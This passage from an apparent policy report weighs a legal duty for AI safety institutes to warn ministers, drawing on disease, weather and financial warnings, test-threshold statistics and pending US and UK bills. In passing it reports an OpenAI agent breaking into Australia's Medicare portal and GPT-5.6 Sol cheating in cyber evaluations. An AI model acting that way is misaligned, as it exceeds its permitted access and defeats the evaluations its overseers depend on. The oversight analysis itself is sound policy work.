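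A tighter law can also speed up reporting. A change in Dutch law reduced reporting delays for infectious diseases, according to *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017*, and the next task was to identify diseases sooner. Even after the change, mumps reports arrived early enough to help control an outbreak in only 49 percent of cases. Late detection is a problem in AI too. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay.

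Governments are less reliable when they have to report to the rest of the world. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares 322 outbreak reports from 2003 to 2009 with the same news on ProMED-mail, an email service for infectious-disease specialists. The WHO published its reports four days later on average, and in one case 54 days later. This is weak evidence that governments broke their duty, because the WHO checks reports before it publishes them and the 24-hour rule took effect only in 2007. But an informal network can spread news of an outbreak sooner than the official route.

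The most serious dispute over late notice concerns Covid-19. The WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. The American government accused China of hiding the outbreak, and China said it had been open and prompt. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the regulations themselves were too slow and cautious for a fast-moving virus.

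In September 2019, before its dispute with China over information, the WHO complained publicly that Tanzania had not shared details of suspected Ebola cases. Tanzania denied having any. The regulations allow arbitration if both countries agree to it, but there is no public record of a government using it to settle a dispute over late notice. The regulations set no penalties, so the main consequence of a late report is embarrassment.

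### Warnings to finance ministers

In November 2016 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned ministers in eight countries about their housing markets. HOFINET's *European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings on Medium-Term Residential Real Estate* lists the countries as Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. According to the ESRB (2016), the trouble in most of them was a combination of household debt and house prices, and the board expected the trouble to build up over years.

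Three years later the board reviewed the eight governments' responses. In the ESRB's *Vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sectors of the EEA countries* (2019), it rated only Austria's and the United Kingdom's policies as both appropriate and sufficient. It then sent formal recommendations to the other six governments, which had to act on them or explain why they hadn't. By February 2022 the board still rated the risks as high in four of those six countries (Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden), according to Unassuming Economist (2022), a blog on housing markets.

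Recommendations may have worked better than plain warnings. When the board wrote to Luxembourg in 2019, the government had proposed but not adopted a law limiting how much people could borrow against their homes, Delano reported. Parliament passed it before the end of the year. In Austria, the authorities responded to the first warning by giving banks non-binding guidance, according to the ESRB (2019). The board recommended binding limits in February 2022, and they took effect that August. House prices and debts had also risen by then, so both governments might have acted anyway.

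In September 2022 the board issued its first general warning about the EU's whole financial system, as energy prices and interest rates climbed. Several countries then made their banks hold more capital, though some had already planned to. No large EU bank failed in the turmoil of March 2023, which could mean that the warning helped, that it was unnecessary, or that the banks were lucky.

Section 58, the British duty to tell the Treasury about risks to public money, is harder to assess. The Bank of England doesn't have to publish its notices, so outsiders can't count how many it has sent or how many came too late.

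### Lawsuits over failed warnings

Courts have rarely held forecasters liable for being wrong. In November 1980 a violent storm caught lobster boats on Georges Bank, off Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service had forecast much milder weather. A buoy that should have measured the wind there had not been working properly. The drowned men's families sued, and a trial judge held the government liable.

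In *Brown v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The judges held that officials made a policy choice when they decided how much to spend on weather equipment and how far to rely on it, and the law protects the government from liability for such choices. The Supreme Court had been less forgiving in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), where a barge ran aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse's light go out. The Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, and sailors relied on it, it had to take reasonable care. An AI institute's forecast would look more like the weather report than the lighthouse, because it depends on judgement and funding.

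The charge in Italy's L'Aquila trial concerned reassurance, although the trial is often described as a prosecution of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. After months of small tremors, six scientists and an official met in the city on 31 March 2009 to discuss the risk. The official, Bernardo De Bernardinis of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were releasing energy, so the situation was favourable. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. According to relatives, some of the victims had stayed indoors because they felt reassured.

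In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The two cases suggest that the director of an AI institute would face little legal risk for a mistaken forecast, but could face more for telling the public that a dangerous model is safe. That gives her a reason to avoid reassuring the public, and perhaps to say as little as possible.

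### How AI compares

Warning duties seem to work best when there is a long history of events, the people giving the warning have no reason to keep quiet, the recipient can act on it, and someone can measure the trigger.

AI has very little history by which to judge warnings. American forecasters deal with about 1,400 tornadoes a year, and the WHO published 2,789 outbreak reports between 1996 and 2019, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*. Numbers that large make it possible to tell whether a warning service is improving. To tell whether a reform had cut false alarms from 75 to 70 percent of warnings, officials would need about 1,250 warnings from before the reform and as many from after it, by the usual statistical standards. The National Weather Service issues 1,250 warnings in about five months. An AI institute that tested twenty models a year, and warned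 about every one of them, would need more than sixty years to issue that many.

The outcome of an AI warning is also hard to judge. A tornado warning usually expires within the hour, and then people can check for damage. If an institute warns that a model can break into water-treatment plants and no attack follows, the institute may have been wrong, the water companies may have improved their defences, or no criminal may have tried yet. Financial warnings are hard to judge for the same reason, which is why economists can't agree on how much good the warnings of 2022 did.

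AI safety institutes are more independent than governments reporting disease outbreaks, but less independent than weather forecasters. Governments can suffer for reporting an outbreak. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries began banning flights from southern Africa within two days. An AI institute sells no models, so it loses no customers by warning about one. But the British and American institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to models, whereas the National Weather Service runs its own radars.

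Outside checks can make up for some of this. In Canada, the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) grades the government's tornado warnings against its own targets. The score rose from 33.3 percent for 2019–21 to 60.7 percent for 2023–24. An outside group could similarly compare UK AISI's warnings with its published test results, but nobody could do this for the American institute while it doesn't publish its evaluations of American models.

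Whether the recipient of a warning can act on it depends on the danger. A family with ten minutes' notice of a tornado can get to the basement. Earlier work by Simmons and Sutter, which Brooks and Correia cite, suggests that increasing the notice saves lives up to about 15 minutes and adds little after that. The ESRB's weakest results came partly from countries whose authorities lacked the legal tools to limit lending.

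A warning about cyberattacks resembles a tornado warning because the people warned can protect themselves. Hospitals and water companies can fix flaws, disconnect machines and watch their networks. A British minister warned that a model helps people make biological weapons would have fewer options. She could ask the developer to delay the release but couldn't order it to, while the European Commission could restrict the model on its market. Governments have no agreed response to a warning that AI systems have begun to build better AI systems. They would probably still want to know, as Burnham did, but they would use the notice to work out what to do.

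### Three successes in ten runs

AI tests produce numbers, so an institute could have a measurable trigger. For example, it could be required to warn the minister if a model completes a test attack in at least 3 of 10 runs. Claude Mythos Preview met that threshold on UK AISI's 32-step network in April 2026.

Ten runs are only a sample of what the model can do. Say that its true success rate is 10 percent, which the minister regards as tolerable. The chance of three or more successes is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

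1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) = 0.07

So the alarm sounds 7 percent of the time for a model that shouldn't set it off. If the true rate is 30 percent, which the minister does want to hear about, the alarm stays silent 38 percent of the time, because the chances of zero, one and two successes are 0.028, 0.121 and 0.233, which add up to 0.38.

Suppose the institute tests twenty models a year. If all of them have a true rate of 10 percent, it should expect 1.4 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 77 percent. If two of the twenty have a true rate of 30 percent, it should expect 1.3 false alarms and 1.2 real ones, so about half of its warnings would be false. That is better than the tornado record, but the chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous models is 62 percent.

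The table shows what other rules would do in a year with eighteen models at 10 percent and two at 30 percent.

| Warn after | Chance of an alarm at a 10% true rate | Chance of silence at a 30% true rate | Expected false alarms a year | Expected misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 runs | 7% | 38% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 of 10 runs | 26% | 15% | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 of 30 runs | 0.2% | 43% | 0.04 | 0.9 |
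| 6 of 30 runs | 7% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 20 of 100 runs | 0.2% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Lowering the bar to 2 successes in 10 catches more dangerous models but raises many more false alarms, the same tradeoff that tornado forecasters face. Extra runs can reduce both kinds of error, but only if the bar is between the tolerable rate and the dangerous one. A bar of 9 in 30 misses slightly more of the dangerous models than 3 in 10 does, because a model with a true rate of 30 percent scores below 30 percent in nearly half of samples. With a bar of 6 in 30, the institute would raise as many false alarms as with 3 in 10 and miss only 8 percent of the dangerous models.

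Repeated testing need not be expensive. The fastest run on UK AISI's hardest network cost about $50, so a hundred runs at that price would cost $5,000. But the statistics assume that each run is a fair and separate trial. A set-up error that gives the model too much access, as happened on that network, affects every run, so repeating the test won't reveal it. Testing one network a hundred times also doesn't show how a model would do against a different one. Adding more kinds of test helps with that but produces more false alarms. If the institute ran five unrelated tests on each of twenty models a year, and raised an alarm whenever a model succeeded in at least 3 of 10 runs of a test, it should expect about seven false alarms, even if every model had a true success rate of 10 percent on every test.

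What counts as a false alarm is also debatable. An attacker with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, provided that the defenders don't notice the failures. A minister who understood this might also want to hear about models with a 10 percent success rate, and then the 7 percent of alarms that looked like errors would be useful warnings.

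### Judgement instead of a number

A duty to warn doesn't need a numerical threshold. Section 58 leaves the Bank of England to judge what counts as a material risk. An AI institute's duty could work the same way, requiring the institute to tell the minister when it judges there is a material risk of a danger that a minister might reasonably want to act on before a model's release.

In the invented water-treatment example, the director has one unrepeated break-in and ten days before the release. Under the 3-in-10 rule, she owes nobody a warning until two more runs succeed. Under a rule like section 58, she would have to write to the minister on Friday evening, because a reasonable minister might want to phone the developer even if the result has only a one-in-three chance of being real. A rule based on judgement also covers dangers that nobody has built a test for, and it lets experts combine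 weak signs from several tests that would not trigger a warning individually.

Its drawback is that AI testers have less experience than the Bank, which has watched many banks get into trouble and whose supervisors can demand a bank's accounts. UK AISI's experts have already misjudged how long their hardest test would last. A duty based on material risk would reduce this problem, because the director would only have to admit that she might be wrong, not predict correctly.

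The bigger problem is that judgement about when to warn can drift. American forecasters have a permanent duty to warn, yet they became more reluctant to issue warnings after 2011, apparently because people had complained about false alarms. A breach would be hard to prove in a case like that, and the reasoning in *Brown* suggests that American judges would be slow to second-guess an institute's expert opinion. Anyone with the test logs, however, could check whether a model had succeeded three times in ten.

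A law could combine the two by requiring a warning when a test crosses a set score or when staff see a material risk that the tests haven't caught. It could also require the director to record each decision not to warn and her estimate of the danger at the time. Researchers discovered the change in tornado warnings only because the National Weather Service had recorded every tornado it missed.

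## Should an AI institute be given a duty to warn?

Legislators know how to write a duty to warn and could write one for an AI institute. Whether they should depends partly on how useful a warning is to a government, and partly on how the duty would change the institute's dealings with ministers and developers.

### The case for a duty

The argument for a duty to warn starts from the premise that surprises about AI are disruptive for governments. The Japanese and South Korean governments both had to redo their AI plans in 2026 because models improved faster than they had assumed. These examples support the premise, but they don't show that a duty to warn would have prevented the surprise, because the experts were surprised too and an institute can only warn about what it already knows. The argument therefore needs a narrower premise, that it is disruptive for a minister to be surprised by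 something the government's own testers had already found.

A warning is worth giving when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *C* is the cost of giving the warning, and *L* is the loss it would prevent. Weather forecasters use the same rule. Suppose ten days' notice of the invented water-treatment result would prevent £50 million of damage and take up £100,000 of officials' time. The government then gains from hearing about the result if there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that the danger is real.

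The director weighs this differently, because she doesn't suffer the damage herself and may lose the minister's trust or the developer's goodwill by sending an unwelcome letter. If sending the letter is a quarter as bad for her as missing a real danger, she will stay silent until the chance of a real danger reaches 25 percent. She would therefore not report a result with a 10 percent chance of being real, even though the government would want to hear about it. A duty makes her use the government's threshold instead of her own.

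This gap matters only if directors withhold information. In Britain, voluntary reporting has mostly worked, as the ministers' letter about Mythos and the directors' letter to Burnham show. No British minister is publicly known to have needed a finding and not received it, though such a case would rarely become public. The clearest lapse came in early 2026, when for two months the institute's published doubling time was one its staff no longer believed.

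It is easier to see why a finding might be muted in Washington. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CAISSI's staff now report informally to people who work for him, so they can tell which results their superiors would like without being given an order.

A duty would also protect the person who gives the warning. If the director can choose whether and when to send a warning, a minister can treat an unwelcome one as a political act. If the law requires it, she can answer that she had no choice, and a junior tester can make the same argument to her. A minister who punished either of them would have to explain to a parliamentary committee why he had punished someone for obeying the law.

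This protection has limits, especially in the United States. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue in their memo for the Federation of American Scientists that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Congress can require an official to report dangers, but it has more difficulty stopping a president from replacing her with someone who won't identify them.

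These arguments support a narrow duty to tell a named minister privately and quickly. The duty would not require the director to be right or to alert the public.

### Six objections

**Developers may end voluntary access.** The British and American institutes test models that companies share voluntarily. A company that knows a bad result will reach a minister within 24 hours has a reason to share less, and it would probably withhold the models it was least sure about. The duty would then not cover the models that most needed a warning. An institute may therefore be more useful if it has wider access, even if it warns more slowly.

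Developers already know that institutes share test results, yet UK AISI was still testing Anthropic's models months after the ministers' letter about Mythos. A legal duty to warn might lead companies to pull out of testing, however, particularly for models they never plan to release. Legislators could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to report the same capabilities themselves, because withdrawing from testing would then do little to avoid disclosure.

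**A duty invites too many warnings.** If the law punished silence but not false alarms, a sensible director would report everything, and the minister's office would stop reading her letters. Still, in the earlier example, with twenty models a year and an alarm at 6 successes in 30 runs, the institute would send only about three letters a year, one or two of them false. Running several kinds of test might bring that closer to one a month, which a minister's office can handle. A duty without fines would also give the director less reason to over-report, and the law could require her to state how likely she thinks the danger is.

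**The institutes lack the staff to carry out a duty to warn.** South Korea's six evaluators can't watch every developer, and a deadline for warnings would pull them away from testing whenever something alarming turned up. A duty might also make ministers complacent, because a minister who has received no warning may conclude that nothing is wrong even if the staff haven't had time to look at the newest models.

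Sending a letter takes little work, however, because the duty concerns what the staff have already found. The complacency is harder to prevent. Every few months, the director could send the minister a list of the important models that her staff had not tested. He would then know that her silence about those models did not mean they were safe, and she would have a good argument for a bigger budget.

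**Ministers may already know the risks and choose not to act.** Burnham had his warning and read it aloud, and on this view the hard part is acting on a warning. A duty might help a reluctant government, which could point to it as a safeguard while ignoring every warning it received.

A duty to warn can't make a minister act, but a written warning records when he was told of the danger. He can't later tell Parliament that he had no warning, and his successor will find the letter in the files. Legislators who want a stronger duty could copy the "act or explain" rule that applies to the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations. They could also name a second recipient for the warnings, outside the government.

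**Warning should be the job of intelligence agencies.** They have secure channels, access to the head of government, and long practice in saying how confident they are. Companies adopt voluntary standards partly because they regard the body that writes them as neutral, and they may trust a testing body less in that role once it starts raising alarms. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI should focus on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

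Intelligence agencies still can't assess a test result that nobody has sent them. Doctors in England must report listed diseases, even though other officials decide how to respond to an outbreak. AI testers could have a similar duty to report to Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee or the American director of national intelligence. That would answer most of the objection, since the institute would report a finding and the intelligence body would decide how strongly to warn. The worry about neutrality would remain, but it would be smaller if the institute's reports were routine and private.

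**A confidential letter would hide the warning from the public.** Citizens would not benefit directly, and they might even be worse off, because a director who has told the minister may feel less need to publish, and a government may feel more entitled to stop her from doing so. This matters most in the United States, where the public evaluations of American models have already stopped.

Some secrecy is necessary because a public warning about an unrepaired flaw also informs attackers. A law could require the institute to publish the number of warnings each year and the text of each one after a fixed delay. The public would still know nothing during the weeks when the warning mattered, which is unavoidable if the duty is to warn privately. So a law that requires the institute to warn a minister should also protect its public reports, or the duty could make matters worse.

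### What the American bills would require

Three bills in the House of Representatives come closest to creating a duty to warn. The best known, whose text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would write the American institute into law. The committee reported it favorably by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the second, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the third, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The table covers the versions published that summer.

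| Provision | Who must act | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments (H.R. 9363) | Nobody, since the director "may" send them | None | National Security Council and the White House science office | None | None |
| Yearly report (H.R. 9363) | Commerce Secretary | The President's budget | Two congressional committees | 90 days | None stated |
| Developers' reports (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Developers of designated models | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities | Commerce Secretary | 7 days | Up to $2 million a day |
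| Notice to Congress (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Commerce Secretary | A report that shows an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Ten congressional leaders | 48 hours | None stated |
| Auditors' referrals (FRONTIER Act) | Licensed private auditors | The auditor determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 72 hours | Loss of licence |

H.R. 9363 would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give it a power to warn, but not a duty. The director could take a finding straight to the National Security Council, and neither the head of NIST nor the Commerce Secretary could object that she had bypassed them.

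The yearly report would have to cover emerging capabilities that matter to national or economic security, including those the director expects AI systems "to plausibly possess in the upcoming years". Biden's 2024 memorandum did not ask the institute for a forecast. But the Secretary, not the director, would send the report, and a jump in capabilities in the summer could go unreported until the following spring.

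The drafters tried to keep developers cooperating. The center couldn't make public what a company had given it without the company's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This answers the objection about access, but a director who wanted to alert hospitals might have to argue with a developer over whether a test result reveals something the company supplied. The bill would also make publishing evaluations optional, so it would not restore the reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing.

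The bill would authorise $20 million a year, and the center would expire five years after enactment. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

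Moran's bill would place the clearest duty on a government official. Developers would have to report accidents, near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, and capabilities, including a model's ability to help attack industrial systems or to speed up AI research unprompted. If the developer in the water-treatment example had run the test itself and finished on Friday, its report would be due by the following Friday. The Secretary would then have until Sunday, the day before the model's release, to tell Congress.

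That timetable depends on the Secretary agreeing that the risk is imminent. If he doesn't, the bill appears to require him to tell Congress only about a developer's follow-up reports, within 30 days of receiving them. His duty also begins only when a developer reports, so if CAISSI's own testers found the break-in, the bill wouldn't require anyone to tell Congress. The recipients include the minority leaders of both chambers, so a warning couldn't stay within one party, but they don't include the president.

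The bill is also open to the objection that it would produce too many warnings. Developers would have to report signs that a model was trying to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access. They could leave out behaviour that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, unless it suggested the model would act the same way in use. If a model cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in UK AISI's cyber evaluations, a thousand tests would produce about 126 episodes of cheating, many of them arguably reportable.

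Apart from the reports companies must make about themselves, the FRONTIER Act's referral is the only one of the five provisions that passes all five tests. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor with continuous access to their records. An auditor who determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to revoke the licence of an auditor who fails to meet these obligations.

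The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days on a final one. Congress would receive a copy of each order. In the water-treatment example, an auditor who reached her conclusion on Friday would have to tell the Secretary by Monday, a week before the release. A government tester at CAISSI who reached the same conclusion would have no such obligation.

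The auditor's threshold for warning is high, however. The bill defines a catastrophe with the same figures as California's SB 53, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A cautious auditor paid by the company she audits could decide that the danger was real but not yet imminent. Only the Secretary's emergency orders would let the federal government restrict a model on these grounds, so it could not do so if a warning failed to persuade him.

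An earlier draft, Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI a larger role. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft, released on 4 June, would have had CAISI certify the auditors and receive their audits. It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year and had it monitor AI progress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. When the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, the FRONTIER Act gave the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

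Other proposals in Congress would set up testing or place duties on companies. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would write CAISI into law and have NIST build testing tools, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, which mentions no duty to alert anyone. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several more proposals. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks.

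### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of those that cleared the science committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said the bills might be combined for a vote in December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that in late November Republicans still hoped to pass the bill establishing the center before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

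Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. That may improve the prospects of a duty to warn Congress, because a House whose majority opposes the president has more reason to want to hear what his officials know. It also makes agreement with the White House harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan released a summary on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the final wording of the auditors' duty was still open.

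More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its chairs. When an AI system malfunctions, its members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and inform Congress's response. This could be quick, but the practice depends on which contacts respond, and it begins after something has gone wrong.

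### Britain's unwritten bill

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a law to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. He expected to legislate the following year, but two years later the institute still had no statutory basis. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill.

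Kyle's promise about access and independence didn't include a duty to warn, but keeping it would make such a duty more useful. The head of an arm's-length body would be freer to say unwelcome things but would have fewer chances to do so, so a written rule about when she must contact a minister would matter more. Binding agreements would also remove much of the objection about access, because a developer couldn't respond to an awkward warning by withdrawing its models.

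### Clearinghouses and coordinators

The Federation of American Scientists makes four recommendations in proposing a clearinghouse for auditors, and none of them is a duty to warn. The clearinghouse would still fit well with the FRONTIER Act, because an auditor whom a company had not chosen would find it easier to tell the Secretary that the company's model was dangerous.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) instead proposes an early-warning system for AI abilities that could be used for harm or for defence. Anyone who found such an ability in a model would send the evidence to a government coordinator, whether or not the law required them to report it. The coordinator would pass "noteworthy" reports to defenders, who would analyse them and respond. The aim is to give the American government and others as much time as possible to respond.

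The idea resembles how security researchers handle software flaws, telling the manufacturer privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing. A dangerous capability is harder to repair, because somebody may get round the developer's safeguards and another company's model will probably have the same ability within months. The people who need the warning are therefore often outsiders, such as water companies or firms that make DNA to order. A coordinator can reach them when a single developer might not know whom to call.

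The word "noteworthy" is the weak point, because it gives the coordinator discretion to hold back a report for the same reasons as the director in the water-treatment example. Legislators could limit that discretion by specifying which kinds of report the coordinator must pass on, to whom and by when. UK AISI and CAISI would be natural choices for coordinator, because their staff could check a developer's evidence by rerunning the test.
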